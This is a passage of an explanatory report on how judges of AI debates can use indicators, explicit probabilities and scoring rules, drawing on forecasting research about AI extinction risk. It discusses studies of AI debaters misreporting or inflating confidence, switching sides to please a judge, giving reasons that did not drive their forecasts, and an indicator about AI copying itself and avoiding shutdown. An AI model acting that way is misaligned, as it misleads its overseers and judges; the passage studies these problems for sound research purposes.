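The wall does not affect the sea, so Alice and Bob can use the glacier without assuming surrogacy. They need to know how much more likely heavy ice loss is when seas are going to rise fast. Suppose the chance of seeing it is 0.7 if seas will rise fast and 0.3 if they will rise slowly. The judge's credence in a fast rise starts at 0.4. If scientists see heavy ice loss, Bayes' rule gives

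P(fast | seen) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61.

If they don't see the indicator, the credence falls to 0.12/0.54, or about 0.22. The break-even probability is a third, so whether the council should build depends on whether the indicator appears. A weaker indicator, with chances of 0.55 and 0.45, would leave the credence above a third either way, so it couldn't change the decision.

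| | Strong indicator | Weak indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it if seas rise fast | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Chance of seeing it if seas rise slowly | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Credence in a fast rise if seen | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Credence in a fast rise if not seen | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| What the council should do | Build only if seen | Build either way |
| Value of measuring it first | 180 million | Nothing |

The last row shows the council's expected gain with and without the measurement. Building the wall gains 3p − 1 on average, after subtracting its price, so building now at p = 0.4 gains 0.2 billion. If the council measures the strong indicator first, it builds with probability 0.46, gaining about 0.83 billion on average when it does, and otherwise keeps its money. Its expected gain is then 0.38 billion, so the measurement is worth 0.18 billion. The council should wait for the measurement if the research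 and the delay together cost less than that. It could also approve the wall now on condition that the ice loss passes an agreed level.

The weak indicator is still evidence and might interest a scientist, but it is useless to the council, which would build regardless of the result. It would be useful if the credence were 0.35, because not seeing it would lower the credence to about 0.31, enough to reverse the decision. At a credence of 0.9, even the strong indicator would be useless. Judges should therefore ask which finding from an indicator would reverse the decision before they spend time on how good the evidence is.

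### Indicators for a question with no past cases

The sea has risen and fallen many times, so scientists have some basis for estimating the chances in the table. There are no past cases to draw on for a question like whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be settled within a year or two tend to have a doubtful connection to the outcome people care about, while clearly relevant questions take decades. The paper's proposal includes conditional trees, in which forecasters start with a distant outcome and work back to earlier events that would change its probability. A good branching event, such as AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, leads to very different forecasts depending on whether it happens, and brings forecasters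 closer to agreement on each branch. The event must also be reasonably likely. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of extinction, but it is so improbable that forecasters should expect to learn very little from asking about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments, tried the method on the extinction question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. Interviewers asked which events would most change each person's estimate, and a team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, then longer on a shortlist. For every question, they estimated how likely the event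 was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers scored each question by what percentage of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. On this measure, the strong sea-wall indicator would score about 12 per cent and the weak one under 1 per cent.

The new questions for 2030 scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions on public forecasting platforms, but their scores were still low. The superforecasters' best question overall, which scored 6.3 per cent, was whether, by 2050, AI systems will have unintentionally killed more than a million people and the world's response will have failed to reduce the risk of similar events. Their best question for 2030 scored 3.6 per cent and was about AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Most of that score came from one respondent,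 who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. With so few respondents, none of the differences between the questions' average scores was statistically significant.

In a separate FRI project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether indicators could settle a disagreement. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent in the first group and 0.1 per cent in the second. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a forum and talking one to one, and were paid to look for questions, usually settled by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds.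 They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers collected forecasts on 33.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Participants who were already worried about AI would be reassured if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

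That figure does not mean that indicators in general are weak, because the sceptics started so low that they could not expect to move far. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it above 1 per cent. A council with a credence of 0.4 and a break-even probability of a third needs a much smaller shift to change its decision. The 5 per cent also covers only a single question, and the researchers did not ask how several answers would combine. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about combinations of four top questions. On average, the forecasters would multiply their estimate by about 11 if all four events happened and cut it to about a third if none did.

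A judge also does not need the debaters to agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* measured whether opponents would move closer together, but Alice can still believe that seas will rise fast after the glacier result goes against her, as long as the judge responds sensibly to that result. This matters because committed opponents seldom change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their critics and found that about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

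### Disagreement about which indicators are relevant

Critics can object that an indicator replaces one uncheckable claim with another. Scientists can measure the glacier, but no measurement will show that the chances of heavy ice loss were 0.7 and 0.3. If the glacier turns out to be stable, Bob will call the indicator strong, which lowers the credence to 0.22, too low to justify the wall. Alice will call it weak, which leaves the credence at 0.35, high enough to justify it. The city will see only one glacier and one century, which is too little to show who was right about the indicator's strength.

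FRI's own results support the objection. *Conditional Trees* asked experts who were worried about AI, as well as the superforecasters, to rate questions. The experts' best question was whether by 2070 there would still be no highly capable AI system that performs well on tests of alignment, meaning that it does what people intend. It scored 14.7 per cent with the experts and 0.4 per cent with the superforecasters. Five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well also ranked the questions by how informative they thought the experts would find them, but their rankings matched the experts' own only weakly. According to *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, such gaps arise because people who disagree often see the world differently and so break the question into different parts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that they have no objective way to check whether people are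 choosing good indicators.

The objection has less force when the judge only needs a rough answer. With a credence of 0.4, a symmetrical indicator like this can change the council's decision once its chances are further apart than about 0.57 and 0.43. If Alice says 0.6 and 0.4 and Bob says 0.8 and 0.2, on either account a stable glacier means the council should not build the wall. The judge may not be able to work out from geological records whether the first figure is 0.6 or 0.8, but the records may well show that it is more than 0.57. Nobody has such records for the extinction question, and the two camps' ratings of the same question differ by a factor of almost forty. Switching to indicators there turns a dispute about the future into an equally wide dispute about how relevant the indicators are. The same can happen when researchers judge proxies for progress in AI alignment.

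People can agree on an indicator and still interpret it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial incident that only technically counts. Exact rules for settling the question help, but they can make it narrower than the original concern.

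### Choosing indicators before the arguments start

Debaters are rewarded for winning, so they will pick indicators that favour them. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, each as good as the strong one, and seas are going to rise slowly. On average, three of the ten will point to a fast rise. If Alice presents those three and the judge hears of no others, the judge's credence in a fast rise climbs from 0.4 to 0.89. If the judge saw all ten, it would fall to about 0.02.

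Proponents of debate can reply that Bob has every reason to present the other seven readings. This works if he knows about them and has room to present them, and if the judge gives seven dull readings their full weight against three alarming ones. The judge can make this easier by asking both debaters, before anyone takes measurements, to list the indicators and estimate how likely each finding would be if seas rise fast and if they rise slowly.

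Fixing these in advance removes most of the advantage of selecting indicators. Before the glacier is measured, the judge's credence has a 0.46 probability of moving to 0.61 and a 0.54 probability of moving to 0.22, which averages 0.4, where it started. If the stated chances are right, Alice cannot expect to raise the judge's credence by proposing an indicator. She can gain only by misstating them. If heavy ice loss is 90 per cent likely whatever the sea does, and she persuades the judge that the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the credence will end up at 0.57 on average. Bob can attack those two figures before either of them knows the result.

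The debaters would still want different lists of indicators. At a credence of 0.4 Alice is winning, because the judge would recommend the wall today. A strong indicator gives Bob a 54 per cent chance of reversing that recommendation and a weak one gives him none, so Alice has reason to oppose any indicator that might change it. If both debaters have to agree on the list, it may include only indicators too weak to affect the recommendation.

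Scientists face a similar problem in adversarial collaborations, where those who disagree jointly design tests that should decide between their theories. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report on one that used AI in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of another such collaboration, warns that insisting on tests for which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises, so that a test concerns a peripheral prediction instead of the theories' main subject. This can happen without anyone being obstructive, and a debater who is ahead has a motive to be.

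The judge should therefore choose from the debaters' proposals and give priority to the indicators most likely to change the decision. A developer could also ask both debaters for indicators and probabilities before telling them which side they will argue. Alice would have no reason to exaggerate what a melting glacier proves, since she might have to argue against the wall. This only works if the developer assigns the sides, whereas in the original debate game the debaters choose their own answers.

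A list of indicators drawn up in advance will miss some developments that change people's estimates. During FRI's project, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. People can also fail to respond to an indicator as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public forecasting series, asks people to forecast four of FRI's indicators and the chance of extinction given each one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they predicted. A council can let debaters add an indicator after the list has closed, but the judge should ask how many others they looked at first.

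## Asking debaters for explicit probabilities

Even with conditional forecasts, the judge still needs a credence in a fast rise, and an indicator only raises or lowers a credence the judge already has. The judge can also leave the claim open and ask Alice and Bob each to give a probability that it is true.

Suppose Alice calls a fast rise "a serious possibility" and Bob calls it "far from certain". They may both mean 0.4, or Alice may mean 0.7 and Bob 0.1, and the judge can't tell which. If they give probabilities, the judge can see whether they disagree and whether the disagreement matters, since the council only needs to know if its credence should be above a third.

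Vague words may cause more trouble when the judge is an AI model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret words for probability, describes earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they believed than to one they disbelieved. A judge that already expects a fast rise might therefore assign a higher probability to Alice's "serious possibility" than a sceptical judge would.

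A judge can also turn a probability into a choice. After paying for the wall, the city gains 2 billion if seas rise fast and loses 1 billion if they rise slowly, so building is a bet at odds of 2 to 1. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats three instructions as equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value: act when the probability exceeds a third, accept a bet at 2 to 1, or count a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm. A judge who doubts a debater's figure can ask the question in all three forms and check whether the answers agree.

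*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that national security experts commonly give vague probabilities in high-stakes decisions, and that defenders of the practice say excessive precision could bias analysts or decision-makers. Few researchers had rigorously tested that defence at the time. A debater can avoid false precision by giving a range such as "between 0.3 and 0.5", which still tells the judge more than "possible".

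### The probability and the confidence behind it

A credence of 0.4 might be based on thousands of years of sea-level records or on a single untested model. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in making it. It divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. In one experiment, each of the three separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

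The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has made a similar distinction in its reports. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, which authors express with a fixed list of terms. "Unlikely" means 0 to 33 per cent and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 per cent, so the boundary between them happens to fall almost exactly at the city's break-even probability.

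IPCC authors have found the likelihood and confidence scales hard to keep separate. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) explains that in the Fourth Assessment Report, one working group mostly used likelihood while another combined it with confidence, and that the panel revised its guidance partly to make the distinction clearer. Author teams still related the two scales in different ways in the Fifth Assessment Report.

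If the council must either build today or never build, and is neutral about risk, its confidence in its estimate of p makes no difference. The expected gain from the wall, 3p − 1, depends only on p, so the council should build at 0.4 whether that estimate is shaky or solid. Confidence matters when the council can wait. If a glacier survey could move the estimate to 0.61 or 0.22, the survey may be worth paying for, but if nothing anyone could learn in the next decade would move it, waiting achieves nothing. The judge should therefore ask each debater for a probability and for what evidence would change it.

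### Why honesty pays when outcomes arrive

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is p and the forecaster reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The expected score is

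p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when the report q equals the credence p. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting their real credence, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A forecaster with a credence of 0.4 expects a score of 0.24 by reporting 0.4, 0.33 by reporting 0.1 and 0.49 by reporting 0.9.

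This holds on average, but any single outcome can reward the wrong answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a model correctly puts the chance of rolling a six at 1/6, but if a six comes up, a model that was certain of it gets a better score. To test how much this noise disrupts training, Levy used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version treated each answer as a percentage chance and graded the model against a single random draw. In one run, the results were closer to those of a model graded on the exact answers, and in another they were closer to those of a model rewarded only for proper formatting.

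### Why a debater has no reason to report 0.4

The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, whereas Alice's reward depends on the judge accepting the case for the wall. Suppose she and Bob both have a credence of 0.4. If both say so, the judge recommends the wall and Bob loses, so Bob has reason to say 0.1. Alice expects this and says 0.9. Neither reports 0.4, so the judge learns nothing from the two numbers beyond which side each debater is on.

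Bob can attack Alice's 0.9, and a judge who punishes obvious exaggeration will make her more careful. But she still has a reason to state the highest number she can defend, which may be far above 0.4 with a weaker judge.

A developer could add a penalty based on the Brier score. If Alice believes a claim has a probability of 0.4 but reports 0.9, her expected score worsens by 0.25. If the exaggeration also raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the penalty deters her only if one point of Brier score counts as more than 0.8 of a win. The penalty might work for forecasts of next year's construction prices, but nobody can apply it to a forecast of sea level at the end of the century until then.

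Human forecasters also discount distant scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a forecaster in the top 1 per cent on one platform on whether the US government would sue any of several technology companies within four years. The forecaster said that a yes would earn them a lot of points, but a no would arrive only years later, when they probably wouldn't care.

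Prizes for the top places cause a similar problem. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others in a tournament of five questions, with a prize for finishing in the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.46 per cent of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2 per cent when distorting one answer in the best way, and 17.3 per cent when distorting two. The incentive to distort a single answer mostly disappears once a tournament has about ten questions, because luck then matters less, but a debate has only one question, two players and one winner.

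Even a rule based on the Brier score can reward misreporting. At the time, the platform Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open and multiplied the result by the share of the question's life for which they had a forecast in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a question resolves as yes after two weeks, and otherwise it resolves as no after a year. If the answer is yes, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it is no, those weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who then drops to zero for the rest of the year wants to minimise

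0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²,

and the best q is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.035), or about 0.74. Someone who believes 10 per cent does best by reporting 74 per cent. Developers therefore need to check the complete reward, including how it handles timing, and not only the formula at its centre.

Debates have an advantage over forecasting tournaments because debaters have to show their evidence to win. Forecasters who compete on accuracy gain by keeping evidence to themselves, and nine of the top ten on the platform Metaculus had commented on no more than about a fifth of their questions. A developer could use the debate to bring out evidence and then ask for the probability from a separate system that gains nothing from either side winning.

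### How confident AI debaters say they are

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on debaters' stated confidence. It reports on 60 three-round debates between ten language models on six policy motions. After each speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher, although the two sides' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

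A debater might reasonably bet more than 50 if it has the stronger side or a weaker opponent. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had models debate copies of themselves, and the average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, the average bet started at 50 and rose to 57.1. When prompted to consider why the opponent might win, the models raised their average bet only from 67.0 to 70.1.

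The debaters bet on whether they would win, not on whether a claim was true, so their bets don't show that a model would give the wrong probability of a fast rise in sea level. The researchers also couldn't establish who had won, because their AI judges often disagreed with each other and sometimes with themselves. But the two sides' bets usually added up to more than 100%, so at least one debater must have been overconfident in those cases, whoever won. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. A judge should still be wary of a debater who reports growing confidence after hearing the other side.

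For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently after rewording. They then described a judge whose character clashed with a model's answer and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched when given no description. If the same happens with factual claims, a debater's choice of side, and any probability it gives to support that side, may reflect the judge more than the debater's own credence.

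The same experiments give some support to debate's central premise, since all four models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their original answer. But another AI model, comparing individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's original answer, rated the arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores arguments on quality could therefore favour a debater who is arguing against its own answer. The questions had no ground truth, and the only judge in the debates was an AI model, so the results don't show how often a debater's original answer would be right on a factual question.

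Researchers have measured confidence in the claims themselves mainly in cooperative debates, where several models discuss a question and try to agree on the answer. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models' confidence after the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 per cent of the time, less often than those given with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, which were right 62.9 per cent of the time. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that between 78.5 and 95.6 per cent of confidence scores, depending on the model, were at the maximum of 100. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, a model reported an average confidence of 98.1 but got only 14.4 per cent right. Models were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after debating than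 after checking their own work alone.

Some evidence suggests that stating confidence helps. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), groups whose members stated their confidence corrected more of their initial mistakes in most settings. Adjusting the numbers for overconfidence did not consistently improve accuracy, which suggests that confidence can help a group choose between answers even when the numbers are too high. For the sea wall, the number itself has to be accurate, because the council must compare it with one third.

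### Whether stated probabilities match internal ones

A model's stated probability may not match the degree of belief that guides its other answers. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment would turn out. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden degree of belief for each case could predict all the responses.

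For the strongest models, a single stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other responses together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet. This suggests that a strong model's stated probability is a good guide to how it would act when nobody is rewarding it for taking a side, though no model in the study was debating. The findings do not show that the probability is correct, since a model can be consistent and wrong.

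In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained to forecast news events. They compared its stated confidence with the estimates of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer will prove right. When the model stated a confidence of about 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for stated confidence and 4.4 for the probe.

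The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the stated confidence did, so for this model it mainly corrected exaggerated confidence levels. For one of two other models, the probe also ranked answers clearly better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a starker contrast in small models, which report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time even though their internal activity contains useful information about whether they are right.

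A probe on Alice might therefore show that when she states a probability of 0.9, her internal confidence is nearer to 0.6. But the researchers trained their probe on thousands of questions with known answers, and its average error rose to 0.140 on news questions from a different source. Nobody has a set of resolved questions about sea levels at the end of a century on which to train or test a probe. A developer who rewarded debaters for scoring well on the probe might also teach them to change the signals it measures.

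### What a judge can do with two numbers

When Alice says 0.9 and Bob says 0.1, the judge can first ask for the reasons behind the gap. Odds make the size of the gap easier to see. Alice's odds of a fast rise are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9, so hers are 81 times his. Heavy ice loss on the strong glacier indicator would multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It would take about five such findings, all independent and pointing the same way, to account for the gap. The judge can ask Alice which findings provide that much evidence, and ask Bob which of them he rejects.

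The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its probability. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the material given to their forecaster. In 460 cases the removal changed the forecast by more than 0.05, but in 107 of those cases (23 per cent) the model's written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation. A judge can run the same kind of test by asking a debater for a new probability without a key study. If Alice called a study decisive but her probability stays at 0.9 without it, the study was not decisive.

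The order of the arguments can also affect an AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges built on three AI models. Among the judges it classed as grounded, those using the Gemma model went from 77.0 to 94.8 per cent accuracy when the argument for the correct statement came first, but fell to 29.3 per cent when it came second. Carro and colleagues, however, found that their judge favoured whoever spoke second. Because the favoured position can differ between judges, a developer should run the debate in both orders. The debaters should also write down their probabilities before seeing each other's.

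If the judge averaged the two numbers, equally extreme debaters on opposite sides would always produce 0.5, whether they gave 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.99 and 0.01. Because the break-even probability is a third, the wall would then be built whatever the evidence, and if break-even were two thirds it would never be built. Averaging would be sensible if Alice and Bob were honest forecasters with different information.

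Treating the numbers as the ends of a range doesn't avoid this. Suppose the credence could be anywhere from l to u, and the judge wants to minimize the largest possible mistake. Building could be worse than not building by up to 1 − 3l, and not building could be worse than building by up to 3u − 1. Building has the smaller worst case when the midpoint of the range, (l + u)/2, is above a third. This is the averaging rule again, so Alice has the same reason to push up the top of the range.

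The judge should therefore base the range on the evidence that holds up in the debate, not on the debaters' opening probabilities. For example, if Alice admits that two of her studies use the same data, and Bob has no answer to the tide-gauge records, the judge might set a range of 0.2 to 0.6.

### When the range includes the break-even probability

With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, the council can choose an option between building the whole wall and not building it. It could delay and vote again after the glacier survey. It could build the foundations now and finish the wall only if the survey finds heavy ice loss. Or it could approve the wall now, with construction starting automatically if ice loss passes an agreed level.

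Suppose the strong indicator's chances are right, and that the foundations account for 0.2 billion of the wall's price, which the city loses if it stops after building them. If the council delays and seas rise fast, the city suffers 0.5 billion in extra flood losses before a later wall is ready. An automatic trigger reduces those extra losses to 0.2 billion by avoiding a second debate and vote. The table shows each option's expected gain compared with never building, in millions, before subtracting the cost of the survey.

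| | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −400 | 200 | 800 |
| Delay and vote again | −30 | 240 | 510 |
| Build foundations, finish if heavy ice loss | −84 | 272 | 628 |
| Build automatically if heavy ice loss | 12 | 324 | 636 |

If the council never builds and the right credence was 0.6, it ends up 800 million worse off than with the best option. If it builds now and the right credence was 0.2, it ends up 412 million worse off than with the trigger. The largest shortfall is 290 million for delay, 172 million for the foundations and 164 million for the trigger. Because the trigger's largest shortfall is the smallest, the judge can recommend it without deciding who is right about the probability.

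The figures depend on the cost of waiting. At a credence of 0.4, waiting is better than building now only if the extra flood losses stay below about 640 million. The table also leaves out some drawbacks. Foundations may be less reversible than they look, because a council that has spent 200 million may feel committed to finishing, and Alice would have reason to propose them to create that commitment. A trigger can't respond to unanticipated evidence, such as a new satellite record that contradicts the glacier data. A later council could also repeal the trigger or dispute whether the measurement counts.

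The debaters will argue about these details too, but a judge can check some of them now. Engineers can price the foundations, and lawyers can say whether the vote would bind the next council. The strength of the indicator is as hard to establish as before.

A wide range alone is not a reason to wait. If the only available indicator were the weak one, which can't change the vote, a council whose best guess is 0.4 should build now, even if it has little confidence in that guess.

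## Scoring forecasts against other judgments

A penalty for exaggerating the chance of a fast rise in sea level depends on an outcome that is decades away. A developer could instead compare Alice's forecast with something available now, such as other careful forecasters' judgments of the same claim. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that reward people based on such comparisons.

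The case for scoring forecasts against other forecasts is strongest where no outcome can help, because the reward can be paid without waiting for one. The forecast of losses if the council signs the contract this afternoon, for example, will never resolve. A flat fee gives a forecaster no reason to do research. Sometimes the outcome would also make the reward worthless. Lehmann gives the example of an employer that asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee will get the money only if the company survives, so the best answer is zero, whatever the real risk. Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem.

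### What one expert's finding says about another's

Suppose the city consults a panel of experts who have each made one finding about the sea, either alarming or reassuring. As with the strong glacier indicator, the chance of an alarming finding is 0.7 if seas will rise fast and 0.3 if they will rise slowly, and everyone starts with a credence of 0.4 in a fast rise. An expert with an alarming finding raises that credence to 0.61. The same expert should now think that a colleague probably found something alarming too, with a chance of

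0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.54.

An expert with a reassuring finding puts that chance at only 0.39.

Peer prediction, a scheme from 2005, uses this difference. The organiser asks each expert whether their finding was alarming, turns the answer into a forecast (0.54 for yes, 0.39 for no) that a randomly chosen colleague will say yes, and gives that forecast a Brier score. Experts who misreport an alarming finding are scored on a forecast of 0.39 when they believe 0.54, which worsens their expected score by (0.54 − 0.39)², or about 0.02. Experts therefore get their best expected score by reporting honestly, as long as their colleagues do too.

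But if every expert says "reassuring" regardless of what they found, and the organiser enters a 0.39 chance of an alarming answer for each of them, everyone scores 0.15. Honest experts would average 0.24, which is worse, and nobody on the dishonest panel gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers who repeatedly played a simple game of this kind soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more, and were less truthful than workers on a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, so flat pay probably worked better there than it would for a forecast that needs a week of research.

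The organiser of a peer prediction scheme also has to know the 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes this requirement by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An expert with an alarming finding expects 54 per cent of the panel to report one, but expects the panel's average prediction to be only 47 per cent, because colleagues with reassuring findings will predict a lower share. The expert therefore expects "alarming" to be more common than predicted, so giving that answer brings the highest expected reward.

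Prelec's original scheme needs a large group and a question with a fixed set of answers. Lehmann found little evidence about whether it works, because most experimenters never explained the scoring. They told participants that honest answers would earn the most. This made answers more accurate, but it might have done so even without the scoring. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes yet for science, policy or business, mainly because people can't understand them.

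That difficulty matters less for AI systems, because training adjusts a system towards whatever earns reward, whether or not anyone explains the scoring rule. For the same reason, a rule that rewards untruthful answers more than honest ones is more dangerous in training than in a survey.

### Predicting the median of an independent group

Paying people when their answers match would be simpler, but it discourages them from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx earns more by labelling it "lynx", because few others will know the species. Similarly, a forecaster who has read an unpublished survey would earn more by ignoring it.

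Reciprocal scoring, the method Karger and colleagues use, reduces this problem by replacing the single partner with a group. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that work independently, and pay each forecaster for being close to the other group's median forecast. If Alice believes the other group is competent and trying to find the truth, her best guess at its median is usually her best guess at the truth.

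How much work forecasters do can depend on how much they expect the others to do. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others must do it too to win the prize.

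In their first study, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in early June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, New York's temperature and the number of earthquakes. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy against the outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win $100 only by lottery. The table also shows the 17 superforecasters, who were scored against outcomes. Errors are standardised so that the control group's average is zero, and lower is better.

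| | Scored against outcomes | Reciprocal scoring | Control | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of the best estimate | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.87 |
| Median error over the full range of forecasts | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 | −0.82 |
| Median minutes spent | 41 | 44 | 37 | 135 |

Participants under reciprocal scoring gave best estimates about as accurate as those of participants scored against outcomes, and both groups beat the control group. The second row uses each person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. On that measure, participants under reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than those scored against outcomes.

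The study doesn't quite test the method, as Lehmann points out. Participants were predicting the judgments of a better panel, not of a group like their own, and the panel's members were themselves trying to match the outcomes. The results are good evidence that people work hard and forecast well when they have to match experts they trust. On a question with no outcome, nothing comparable keeps the experts accurate.

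The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19. They gave a baseline forecast, then one for each of 13 policies (two of which were bundles), assuming the government adopted it immediately. Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster based on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

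The teams could not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together, they expected the greatest benefit from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent over 40,000 deaths that year. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later studies by other researchers. One study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 second from bottom. Later studies also found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had placed near the bottom. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found weak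 evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they described was stricter than most that American states imposed. The later studies also had to estimate what would have happened without each policy, so these comparisons test the forecasters' judgments against other judgments.

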